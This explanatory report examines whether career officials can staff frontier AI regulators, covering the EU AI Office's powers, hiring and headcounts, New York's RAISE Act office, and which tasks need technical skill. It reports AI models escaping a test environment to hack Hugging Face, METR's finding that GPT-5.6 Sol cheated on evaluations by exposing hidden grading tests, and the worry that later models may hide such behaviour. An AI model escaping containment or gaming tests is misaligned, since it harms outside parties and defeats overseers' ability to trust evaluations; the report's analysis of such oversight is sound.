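# Staffing a frontier AI regulator: can career officials without industry or research experience do the work?

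## The first AI regulators, their powers and the people they have hired

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and a few others make these models, and a single one can write software, answer questions in most sciences and work through long tasks on a computer. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and counts a developer as "large" above $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that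 a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and places extra safety duties on its developer.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has named four such risks in its guidance: AI that helps someone mount a biological attack, loss of control over a model, AI that carries out cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, 2026). An incident in July 2026 involved two of them, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of it from a corporate blog.

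A frontier AI regulator is a public authority with legal power to make developers hand over information, to make them change or withdraw a model, and to fine them for breaking the rules. To use these powers, its staff have to read a company's safety documents, decide whether to believe them, run or commission tests, build a case file and defend the resulting decision against the company's lawyers.

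A testing institute does part of a regulator's work without the legal power. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), launched by the government in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. An early recruitment notice, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, gives its purpose as examining, evaluating and testing frontier models and making that work available to the world. In its job adverts, AISI stresses its direct lines to the prime minister's office and its work with frontier developers. Those developers cooperate voluntarily, as AISI cannot compel a company to give it access to a model, impose fines or take a product off the market. Until August 2026 the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, was in much the same position. It could ask for access, but The Next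 Web reports that it struggled to get it for some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI, a research body, had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Even a research body, then, employs many people who are not researchers. A regulator also needs lawyers and case handlers, because a finding that a model is dangerous has no effect until someone turns it into a decision that will hold up in court.

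Many of the people available to work at an AI regulator are generalists, meaning officials, lawyers and policy staff who have never built or studied AI models. Specialists, who have done technical work on AI or its security, are few, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. To judge whether generalists can do the work, it helps to know what powers the first regulators have and whom they have hired. There is less public information about their hiring than the confidence of the debate suggests.

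### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* places it inside the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The Office is subject to that department's management plan and to the Commission's internal procedures, so it hires staff the same way the Commission does.

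The EU's AI Office also does much more than supervise frontier developers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers. Four of the units deal with robotics, innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and health. The supervisors work mainly in the other two, Regulation and Compliance (unit A.2) and AI Safety (unit A.3), which assesses models with systemic risk. The office's total headcount is several times the number of people supervising OpenAI and its competitors.

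Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has had powers of increasing severity, which Christoph (2026) sets out article by article in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 91 it can require a developer to supply technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on the model and other evidence of compliance. Its other powers depend on this one, because without reliable information the office cannot tell whether a developer is meeting its duties.

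Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself when the documents don't settle the matter, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office, sends a formal alert about a systemic risk. The office can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

Under Article 93, the office can require a developer to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before it demands access or corrective measures, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph points out that this closely resembles EU competition law, where companies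 often settle investigations by promising to change their conduct. Commission officials have long experience negotiating such settlements.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed 9 billion euros. As adopted, the article applies the same cap to companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access. A Politico report, relayed in Greek by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), also gives the higher cap for these failures. Christoph gives a cap of 1% or 7.5 million euros for them, which appears to be a mistake, as the 1% figure belongs to Article 99, on misleading information to national authorities.

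### What the Act requires of the staff

The AI Act sets stricter staffing requirements for national authorities than for the AI Office. Article 70 requires each member state to give its authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities must have enough permanently available staff whose expertise includes an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, along with data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Member states must review these needs every year.

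Article 64 requires the Commission to develop the Union's expertise and capabilities in AI through the AI Office, and member states to facilitate the office's tasks. It does not list the competences staff must have, require a sufficient number of staff or provide for an annual review. A member state would breach Article 70 if it staffed its authority only with lawyers, but it is much harder to say when the Commission would breach Article 64.

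This is odd, because the AI Office has the harder technical job. National authorities mostly oversee AI inside products and services, while the office alone supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The likely reason is that EU legislators tell member states what to provide but by custom leave the Commission to organise its own departments. Read generously, Article 64 still imposes a duty to build up expertise, and the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) gives the need for specialised technical and governance expertise as a reason for the office's existence. But Article 64 can't be used to test whether a particular unit, or its head, knows enough, so that has to be judged from the office's hiring.

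### The hiring record since 2024

The earliest staffing plan for the AI Office became public through a leak in February 2024, when Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported on the minutes of a meeting between the Commission and diplomats from the member states. The office would need some 100 staff, of whom 80 would come "from elsewhere" and 20 would transfer from within the Commission. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that questioned the financing and wanted assurance that the office would have enough staff. The minutes, as Kroet relays them, contain no promise that the 80 would be AI experts, although people sometimes read the figure that way. "Elsewhere" could also mean a national ministry or a law firm.

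By the launch in May, the plan had grown to 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers and policy specialists. Kroet (2024) reported that the office still had to recruit about 80 of them. The other 60 or so were already there, because the Commission built the office by restructuring an existing AI unit. The Commission had therefore hired a large minority of the planned staff before the AI Act became law. Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, said the 140 would give the Commission the "necessary expertise", according to Silicon Republic's *EU creates dedicated AI Office to help implement new rules*.

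The AI Office's first managers came largely from inside the Commission. Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, took charge of the office, and Kilian Gross, who had run AI policy at DG CONNECT, took the compliance unit. Gross's earlier unit had drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and followed the negotiations until its adoption, according to IAPP's *Kilian Gross*. Few people can know the statute better, which is a qualification for running a compliance unit, but testing a model requires different knowledge.

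The two posts that most plainly called for technical judgement, head of the AI safety unit and lead scientific adviser, stayed empty. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) cited an internal source who did not expect an announcement before the summer. Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators on the AI Act, was rumoured to be taking over the safety unit (Table.Media, *Executive Moves*, 2024, citing the French outlet Contexte). He was not appointed, and the post stayed vacant for another year and a half.

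The Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for posts below the office's leadership in two rounds, in March and July 2024, Transformer reports. The safety unit's first staff member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, an American research institute. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. The unit had no permanent head during this time, and Sioli was filling in.

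The vacancies drew sharp criticism. More than 100 days after the office was set up, *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written by Petropoulos and Reddel for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued that the Commission should not fill the scientific adviser's post from its own ranks. Expertise in advanced AI is rare in Europe and pays extremely well in industry, they wrote, so an EU official is very unlikely to have it. They added that the adviser would influence recruitment, and that a weak appointment would make other posts harder to fill because good scientists are reluctant to join a body whose scientific lead they do not respect. They contrasted the office with the British institute, which had gathered more than 50 years' worth of experience in frontier companies within three months of its founding, and with its American counterpart, which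 had made Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, its head of AI safety.

The first step of the critics' argument is hard to dispute. The second is weaker, at least in its strong form, because Brauner, Möller and Grosse-Holz all joined a unit with no head and an office with no scientific adviser. Staff departures support the critics better. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by August 2026, as he confirmed to Politico. However, none of these accounts gives the reasons for leaving, and people also leave well-led bodies.

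The Commission filled one post from inside and one from outside. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit would go to Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. He started in January 2026. The adviser's post took longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the University of Oxford announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a professor there, as enforcement of the Act began in August 2026. According to the university's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he works on the verification and control of stochastic systems. He develops methods for establishing that a system whose behaviour involves chance will stay within specified limits. This field is related to the testing of large language models but distinct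 from it. His appointment nevertheless met the request Petropoulos and Reddel cared about most, which was for an outside scientist as adviser.

### How many people work in the safety unit

Published figures for the safety unit range from 35 to "over 40", but the 35, reported by Transformer, is the number of additional people that the whole AI Office planned to recruit by the end of 2025. The Office then had more than 125 staff.

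The highest figure for the safety unit comes from the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament in the months before August 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Then on 28 July The Next Web reported that the unit had 36 staff, and a few days later Politico reported 37.

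Nobody has published an explanation of the gap. Departures may explain part of it, and the Commission may also have counted people whom journalists left out, such as trainees, national officials on loan or recruits who had signed but not yet started, but these are guesses. The unit probably had between 36 and a little over 40 people in the month when it received its powers, and the difference hardly matters for most purposes.

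In July 2026 the European Commission published a call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), for about 40 contract agents, who are staff on fixed-term contracts outside the permanent civil service. The recruits would join the compliance and safety units over the course of 2027, if the budget allowed. On 31 July AP reported that the EU was expanding the office "with an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that the number of supervisors had just doubled. The same day, the Commission confirmed to Politico that it was looking for contract agents for two units.

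The 38 and the "approximately 40" are therefore probably the same posts, though no source explicitly confirms this. AP may instead have mistaken the safety unit's existing staff for an expansion, since 38 is one more than Politico's count. Either way, 38 new supervisors did not start work in August 2026, because applications were open until 8 September.

In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the office wanted 53 more people because the Commission was proposing to centralise more of the Act's enforcement in Brussels. It is unclear how far the 40 posts for 2027 overlap with those 53.

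| Figure | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 | February 2024 | Planned staff, whole office | Kroet |
| 140 | May 2024 | Planned staff, whole office | Kroet |
| over 125 | Autumn 2025 | Staff in post, whole office | Transformer |
| 35 | Autumn 2025 | Further hires planned by the end of 2025, whole office | Transformer |
| 53 | November 2025 | Further hires planned for centralised enforcement | Bertuzzi |
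| over 40 | Before August 2026 | Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | 28 July 2026 | Safety unit | The Next Web |
| 37 | 2 August 2026 | Safety unit | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |
| 38 | 31 July 2026 | "Additional" staff, probably the posts for 2027 | AP |
| about 40 | July 2026 | Contract-agent posts for 2027, compliance and safety units | European Commission |

In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Their complaint was about the number of staff. Who the staff are is a separate question, and harder to answer.

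### Are they generalists?

Virkkunen's reply said that the majority of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". This is the main evidence that the unit is not staffed mostly by lawyers. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the revelations about Mythos.

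If that is right, the simplest worry, that officials with no technical training are supervising OpenAI, is wrong for the unit that matters most. But a "technical background" could mean ten years defending corporate networks or experience training language models at a frontier company, and people with those two backgrounds could do quite different things with a developer's report on loss of control. Cybersecurity experience is directly relevant to one of the Commission's four systemic risks and to whether a developer can keep its model from being stolen. It helps less in judging whether a model would assist in a biological attack. A "majority" of a little over 40 people could also mean 22 of them or 38.

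The Commission does not appear to have published a breakdown of staff by previous employer, which would settle much of this. Politico reports that it routinely keeps the names of junior staff private. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of the Politico report, names only three people from the unit: Delescluse, Möller and Schellaert, who has left. Brauner and Grosse-Holz bring the public list to five, four of whom had worked for an AI company, a research institute or AISI. It would be a mistake to extrapolate from this list, because journalists are more likely to write about a recruit from Google than one from a national telecoms authority.

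A more specific worry is that the office has hired legislative aides who helped write the AI Act in Parliament and now enforce it. There is no public evidence of this so far. The closest case is the report about Tudorache, but he was an elected member, not an aide, and he did not get the job. Some of the unnamed staff may be former aides, but the argument about generalists should not rely on that possibility.

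The premise is much more accurate for the managers. Sioli, Gross and Delescluse all came from within the Commission. Delescluse has worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and the distribution of EU funds for technology. Politico says he has no specific experience in AI safety, but he does have research training, with a doctorate in neuroscience from Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris. The AI safety unit therefore has mostly technical staff under a career official.

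The call for 2027 suggests that the Commission means to keep mixing the two. It describes four profiles, all of whom would work in mixed teams. Technology specialists would design and run evaluations and investigate infringements. The call lists ten kinds, from people who test models for dangerous abilities to experts in computing hardware and in forecasting. Legal officers need at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on compliance work, and must know the legal problems that AI raises. Operations specialists would keep track of dealings with each developer and notice missed deadlines, and paralegals would manage the case files. An understanding of AI is only "an asset" for operations specialists and paralegals, as experience of regulation is for technology specialists. The call does not divide the 40 posts among the profiles, so it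 is unclear how much of the new capacity will be technical.

### New York and Washington

New York is building the nearest American equivalent. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the act and can write rules under it. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Large developers must publish a safety framework, register, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Most of these duties produce documents, so much of DIGIT's early work will be reading them.

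DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). WRFA's report describes his duties but not his earlier career. Staff from the state's financial regulator, who the state says have expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI, were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were to follow within weeks or months. On 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York has thus begun much as Brussels did, with people from an existing department, except that its department has spent years examining banks and insurers.

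The federal government has no comparable regulator. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. He was a corporate lawyer for more than two decades and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. He has an engineering degree, but AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry.

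Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the careers of the other three leaders. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is a lawyer who worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and as chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell. Emil Michael was chief business officer of Uber before he became the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. All four studied law. Two have business experience in the technology industry, but nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the four has built or studied an AI model. Ferguson is the only person in the bodies discussed here who is clearly a former legislative aide. The early reports name no staff below the four, which may matter less for a body that writes a report and coordinates departments than for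 one that has to evaluate a model.

The dispute over whether career officials can do this work is sharpest in Brussels. Critics such as Petropoulos and Reddel argue that a regulator cannot judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, or attract people who can, unless top scientists lead it. They also argue that promoting familiar officials wastes the few posts that might bring such scientists in. The Commission's case, pieced together from Virkkunen's reply and the call for staff, is that most of the safety unit is already technical and that enforcing a statute also takes lawyers, investigators and managers who know how the institution works.

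## Which tasks need technical experience and which do not

A case against an AI developer involves about seven tasks, from deciding that the law covers a model to defending an order in court. Lawyers and career officials do some of these tasks better than a machine-learning researcher would. In others, a regulator without technical staff will make mistakes without noticing, because a report on weak tests can look as complete as a report on strong ones.

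| Task | What a generalist can usually do | What takes technical experience | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models the law covers | Apply the computing threshold and check notifications | Spotting a dangerous model below the threshold | A capable model escapes supervision |
| Reading the safety framework and model report | Find gaps, contradictions and broken promises | Judging whether the tests were hard enough | The regulator accepts weak tests |
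| Drafting a request for information | Set out the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Knowing which records would settle the question | The developer's answer is true but useless |
| Running or commissioning an evaluation | Manage contracts, access and confidentiality | Getting the model to show its full ability | The model looks safer than it is |
| Judging safeguards | Check that the promised safeguards exist | Estimating how hard they are to get around | The regulator takes a model that refuses for one that is unable |
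| Responding to an incident | Enforce deadlines, secure evidence, coordinate authorities | Working out the cause from technical logs | The regulator adopts the developer's explanation |
| Writing an order | Handle procedure, reasoning and proportionality | Choosing a remedy that works and that staff can verify | A court annuls the order, or the developer obeys it and the risk remains |

### Coverage, reports and requests

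Deciding which models the law covers is mostly arithmetic. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of a model's parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold. An official can do this calculation but often won't have to, because developers must notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

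Computation is only a rough proxy for danger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an American regulator that would approve frontier models before release, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If so, two years after a model is trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a developer could match its performance with an eighth of the computation, well below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more firms above the threshold.

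The AI Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. To use that power, someone at the AI Office has to follow the field closely enough to notice such a model. This is harder with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human oversight, because their risks depend partly on the tools and permissions that users give them.

The next task is reading what the developer sends. Most large developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, although Meta has refused. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework, which sets out how they will identify and reduce risks, and then a report on each model with its evaluation results. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers are expected to choose measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art" and justify the choice, since the code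 mostly does not prescribe particular tests.

A generalist who has spent years reading reports from banks or telecoms companies will notice that a risk in the framework is missing from the model report, or that a test result should have triggered a safeguard and didn't. But careful reading alone won't show whether the tests were state of the art. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that unless a claim about what a model can do comes with an account of how the testers drew out the ability, it is only a claim about one test set-up. To judge the tests, a reader has to know what other set-ups were possible.

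The same gap appears in requests for information. A lawyer knows that a request must give its legal basis and purpose and specify what the developer has to supply. But if the AI Office asked for "all results of cyber evaluations", the developer could truthfully send a table of scores that didn't show how long the model had to work on each task, which tools it had, how many attempts it made or whether its safeguards were switched on. Staff would then have to write again while the model stayed on the market.

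### Why weak testing makes a model look safe

If the documents leave doubts, the AI Office can test the model or pay someone else to test it. The hardest part of a test is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the aim as the score a model could reach with about as much extra effort as a motivated bad actor would put in. That effort may include better prompts, further training or more computing time.

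Mistakes in eliciting a model's abilities nearly always lower its score. If a model legitimately completes a difficult hacking task, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it confusing instructions, poor tools or too little time. Less skilled or hurried testers therefore find fewer dangerous abilities. This can happen without anyone cheating, and a developer that wants to release a model has little commercial reason to keep looking.

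AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests in which researchers gave models different token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and write before it has to stop. For about 8% of the cyber tasks, models succeeded only with at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

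An agent with a small token budget will run out on the longest tasks first. In AISI's data, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled human would need: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models could succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours. A regulator that saw only the 2-hour figure would greatly underestimate the models.

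These lengths are approximate because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Extra computing time doesn't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because agents benefit most from extra time when they can check their own work, for instance by running code.

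A flat result is therefore ambiguous. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that it can mean either that more computation doesn't help or that the test's design stopped the model from using it. Telling these apart takes people who have run such tests and know what a model does when it is stuck. They also have to decide when to stop, since further improvement is always possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the right amount of effort as an open question.

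A regulator that commissions an evaluation from outside still needs someone with technical experience to judge the work. A generalist can write "state-of-the-art elicitation" into a contract but can't tell whether the contractor delivered it. The AI Office must also find the computing power for evaluations. Gardhouse and colleagues say its strategy for doing so is unclear, whereas AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

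### Safeguards, incidents and orders

A model can be harmless because it lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon or because its safeguards stop it from helping. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because further training can easily remove safeguards but can't as easily add missing knowledge. A regulator therefore needs test results from before and after the developer adds safeguards.

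*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) shows, with models that are now old, how compliance figures alone can mislead. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough that models almost never refuse to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same dangerous knowledge, scoring 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the researchers' dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% on knowledge. Judged by compliance alone, o1 and Gemini would look equally safe, although someone who stole the models and removed their safeguards would gain much more from o1.

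A generalist can learn to ask for both sets of results. Judging whether the safeguards suffice is harder, because a model that refuses plain requests may still comply after a skilled attacker spends a week rephrasing them. The cybersecurity background common in the AI Office's safety unit should help most with this judgment, because people who have broken into systems for a living tend not to be reassured by a refusal.

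Responding to an incident like the hack of Hugging Face takes both kinds of staff. Officials have to enforce reporting deadlines, secure the logs before anyone overwrites them, and coordinate with national authorities, while technical staff have to work out what happened. When an AI agent does harm, the cause may be the model, a tool it used, the permissions it had or some combination of these, and several companies may hold the evidence. The code of practice requires the developer to investigate and propose what the regulator should do, but the Commission has discretion over whether to act. If nobody at the AI Office can challenge the developer's account of the cause, the Commission will have no serious alternative to the developer's proposal.

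Lawyers rightly lead the writing of the final order, because the company has a right to be heard, the remedy must be proportionate, and the reasoning must connect each finding to evidence. But even if the procedure is good, a court can annul an order whose technical findings are weak. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a fine of 1.06 billion euros on the chipmaker Intel because it found the European Commission's economic analysis of Intel's rebates incomplete, even though the Commission had enforced competition law for decades and had plenty of competition lawyers. An order against an AI developer would rest on model evaluations much as the Intel fine rested on economic analysis, and the developer's own researchers would check those evaluations for errors.

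Specifying a remedy is a separate technical problem. If the regulator orders a developer to "reduce the model's ability to assist cyberattacks", the developer could respond by just blocking a list of words. Someone has to know which changes would lower the risk and how to test whether they did.

### One model, three test results

A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows some of what a reader of model reports needs to know. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measured the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can keep running.

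The method has three steps. METR first establishes how long skilled humans take over each task. It then runs the model on the tasks, more than 100 coding problems that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task. One can write such a curve as

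p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a human needs, h the time horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 9% of the time on tasks ten times as long. A horizon of 11 hours thus doesn't mean that one can hand the model 11 hours of work and rely on the result.

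GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of the tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up.

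The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR's summary gives none |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It had given the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top was almost 900 times the bottom when METR left out the cheating attempts, because several of the long tasks then had no data.

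A developer's model report could give only the 11.3 hours and truthfully say that it followed METR's usual method. But that method counts cheating attempts as failures, which assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting the attempts as successes assumes instead that breaking into the test is as good as doing the work. That is absurd for a customer who wants working software, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks might disagree, because finding and exploiting a hole in the test environment is an ability that matters. The 270 hours is also far longer than the longest tasks in the test, so the figure comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

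A useful request to this developer would include at least these questions:

- How many attempts did the testers classify as cheating, and how long were the tasks concerned?
- What is the horizon under each of the three treatments, with confidence intervals?
- What did the instructions tell the model about forbidden methods? METR thinks the wording can affect how often a model cheats.
- How many tokens did the model have for each task, and was its success rate still rising when they ran out?
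- Did the testers use the version on sale or one without safeguards?
- Can the regulator read the full records of the longest attempts, including the ones that the testers counted as honest?

A lawyer could send this list of questions, but it could only be written because people at METR read what the model had done, recognised an exploit and recalculated the score. The next model may spoil a test in a way that isn't on the list, and a regulator whose staff can only repeat earlier questions will miss it. The regulator also needs someone who can follow code to read the records it receives in reply to the last question.

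Even then, the staff would have to judge the model on other evidence. METR used the long-term trend and further test scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models.

METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer incidents in a later report may well reflect an improvement, but an official needs some knowledge of how developers train and monitor models to see why they might not.

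### Doing the work and discussing it

Even so, some supervisors may not need to have trained a model. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it. A person can acquire interactional expertise by spending enough time with practitioners, without doing the work. Collins and Evans argue that it can support technical judgements as good as a practitioner's.

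Their main example is Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors four kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced background noise to the necessary level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the large detectors would need to get enough light, and it had not. Barish agreed that the new configuration could introduce new sources of noise, but he thought dealing with them would be tedious engineering and no threat to the project.

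A regulator should ask the same sort of question about a model report, which is whether the test set-up matches what people will use. Collins asked it without having built any part of a detector, but he was drawing on the objections of a dissenting LIGO scientist, and he could recognize that they were strong because he had spent years around the physicists.

Experiments provide some further support. In an "imitation game", a judge from a field questions a real practitioner and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly ten years of close contact with physicists. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the dialogues to remove signs of personal style, which made the test easier for him. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges could not distinguish people with long exposure to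 a group's language from full members, but could pick out people without it. A review in American Scientist objected that the experiments treat ordinary abilities, such as seeing colours, as forms of expertise. That objection weakens the general theory more than the physics result, but the physics result comes from only one sociologist.

Interactional expertise seems to be enough for much of a regulator's work. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, observes that managers of large scientific projects rely on it to choose between technologies, and reviewers to judge work they have never done. Committees that make technical decisions mostly talk rather than run experiments. Reading a model report, questioning a developer's researchers and deciding whether safeguards suffice are closer to these tasks than to building a model.

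Running an evaluation or reconstructing an incident from logs takes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's technical work. Collins ran into trouble without it when he tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

A short course won't produce interactional expertise either. According to Collins, people who only read published papers can't tell which ones specialists ignore, and a clear explanation can leave readers thinking they understand more than they do. A decade among physicists is an extreme standard, and Collins and Evans accept that their test may be "impossibly high" for most researchers. They suggest that people ask themselves what kind of question they could not answer. A fair test for an official at the AI Office might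 be whether they could have thought to ask about cheating before METR published its results.

Interactional expertise also depends on having experts to talk to, and Collins and Evans suspect that it decays without them. In a regulator without specialists, generalists could learn the language of the field only from the developers they supervise, and they would also learn the developers' view of which risks are worth worrying about.

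### The case for generalists

The best theoretical case for generalists comes from "management-based regulation", which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer described in 2003. Under this approach, the law requires firms to analyse their own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan. They argued that it suits industries where firms differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure results directly, and gave food safety as one example. A food inspector can check that a company has identified where contamination could occur, has set limits at those points and keeps records showing it stays within them, all without knowing how to run a cannery.

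The EU's code of practice is broadly similar. Developers write the framework, set the capability levels at which extra safeguards apply, and report whether they kept to them. An auditor or a lawyer can check much of this, including whether the company ran the tests it promised before release, whether someone with authority signed the decision, and whether the planned safeguard existed on the day the model went on sale. These checks matter, and a machine-learning researcher might find them too tedious to do properly.

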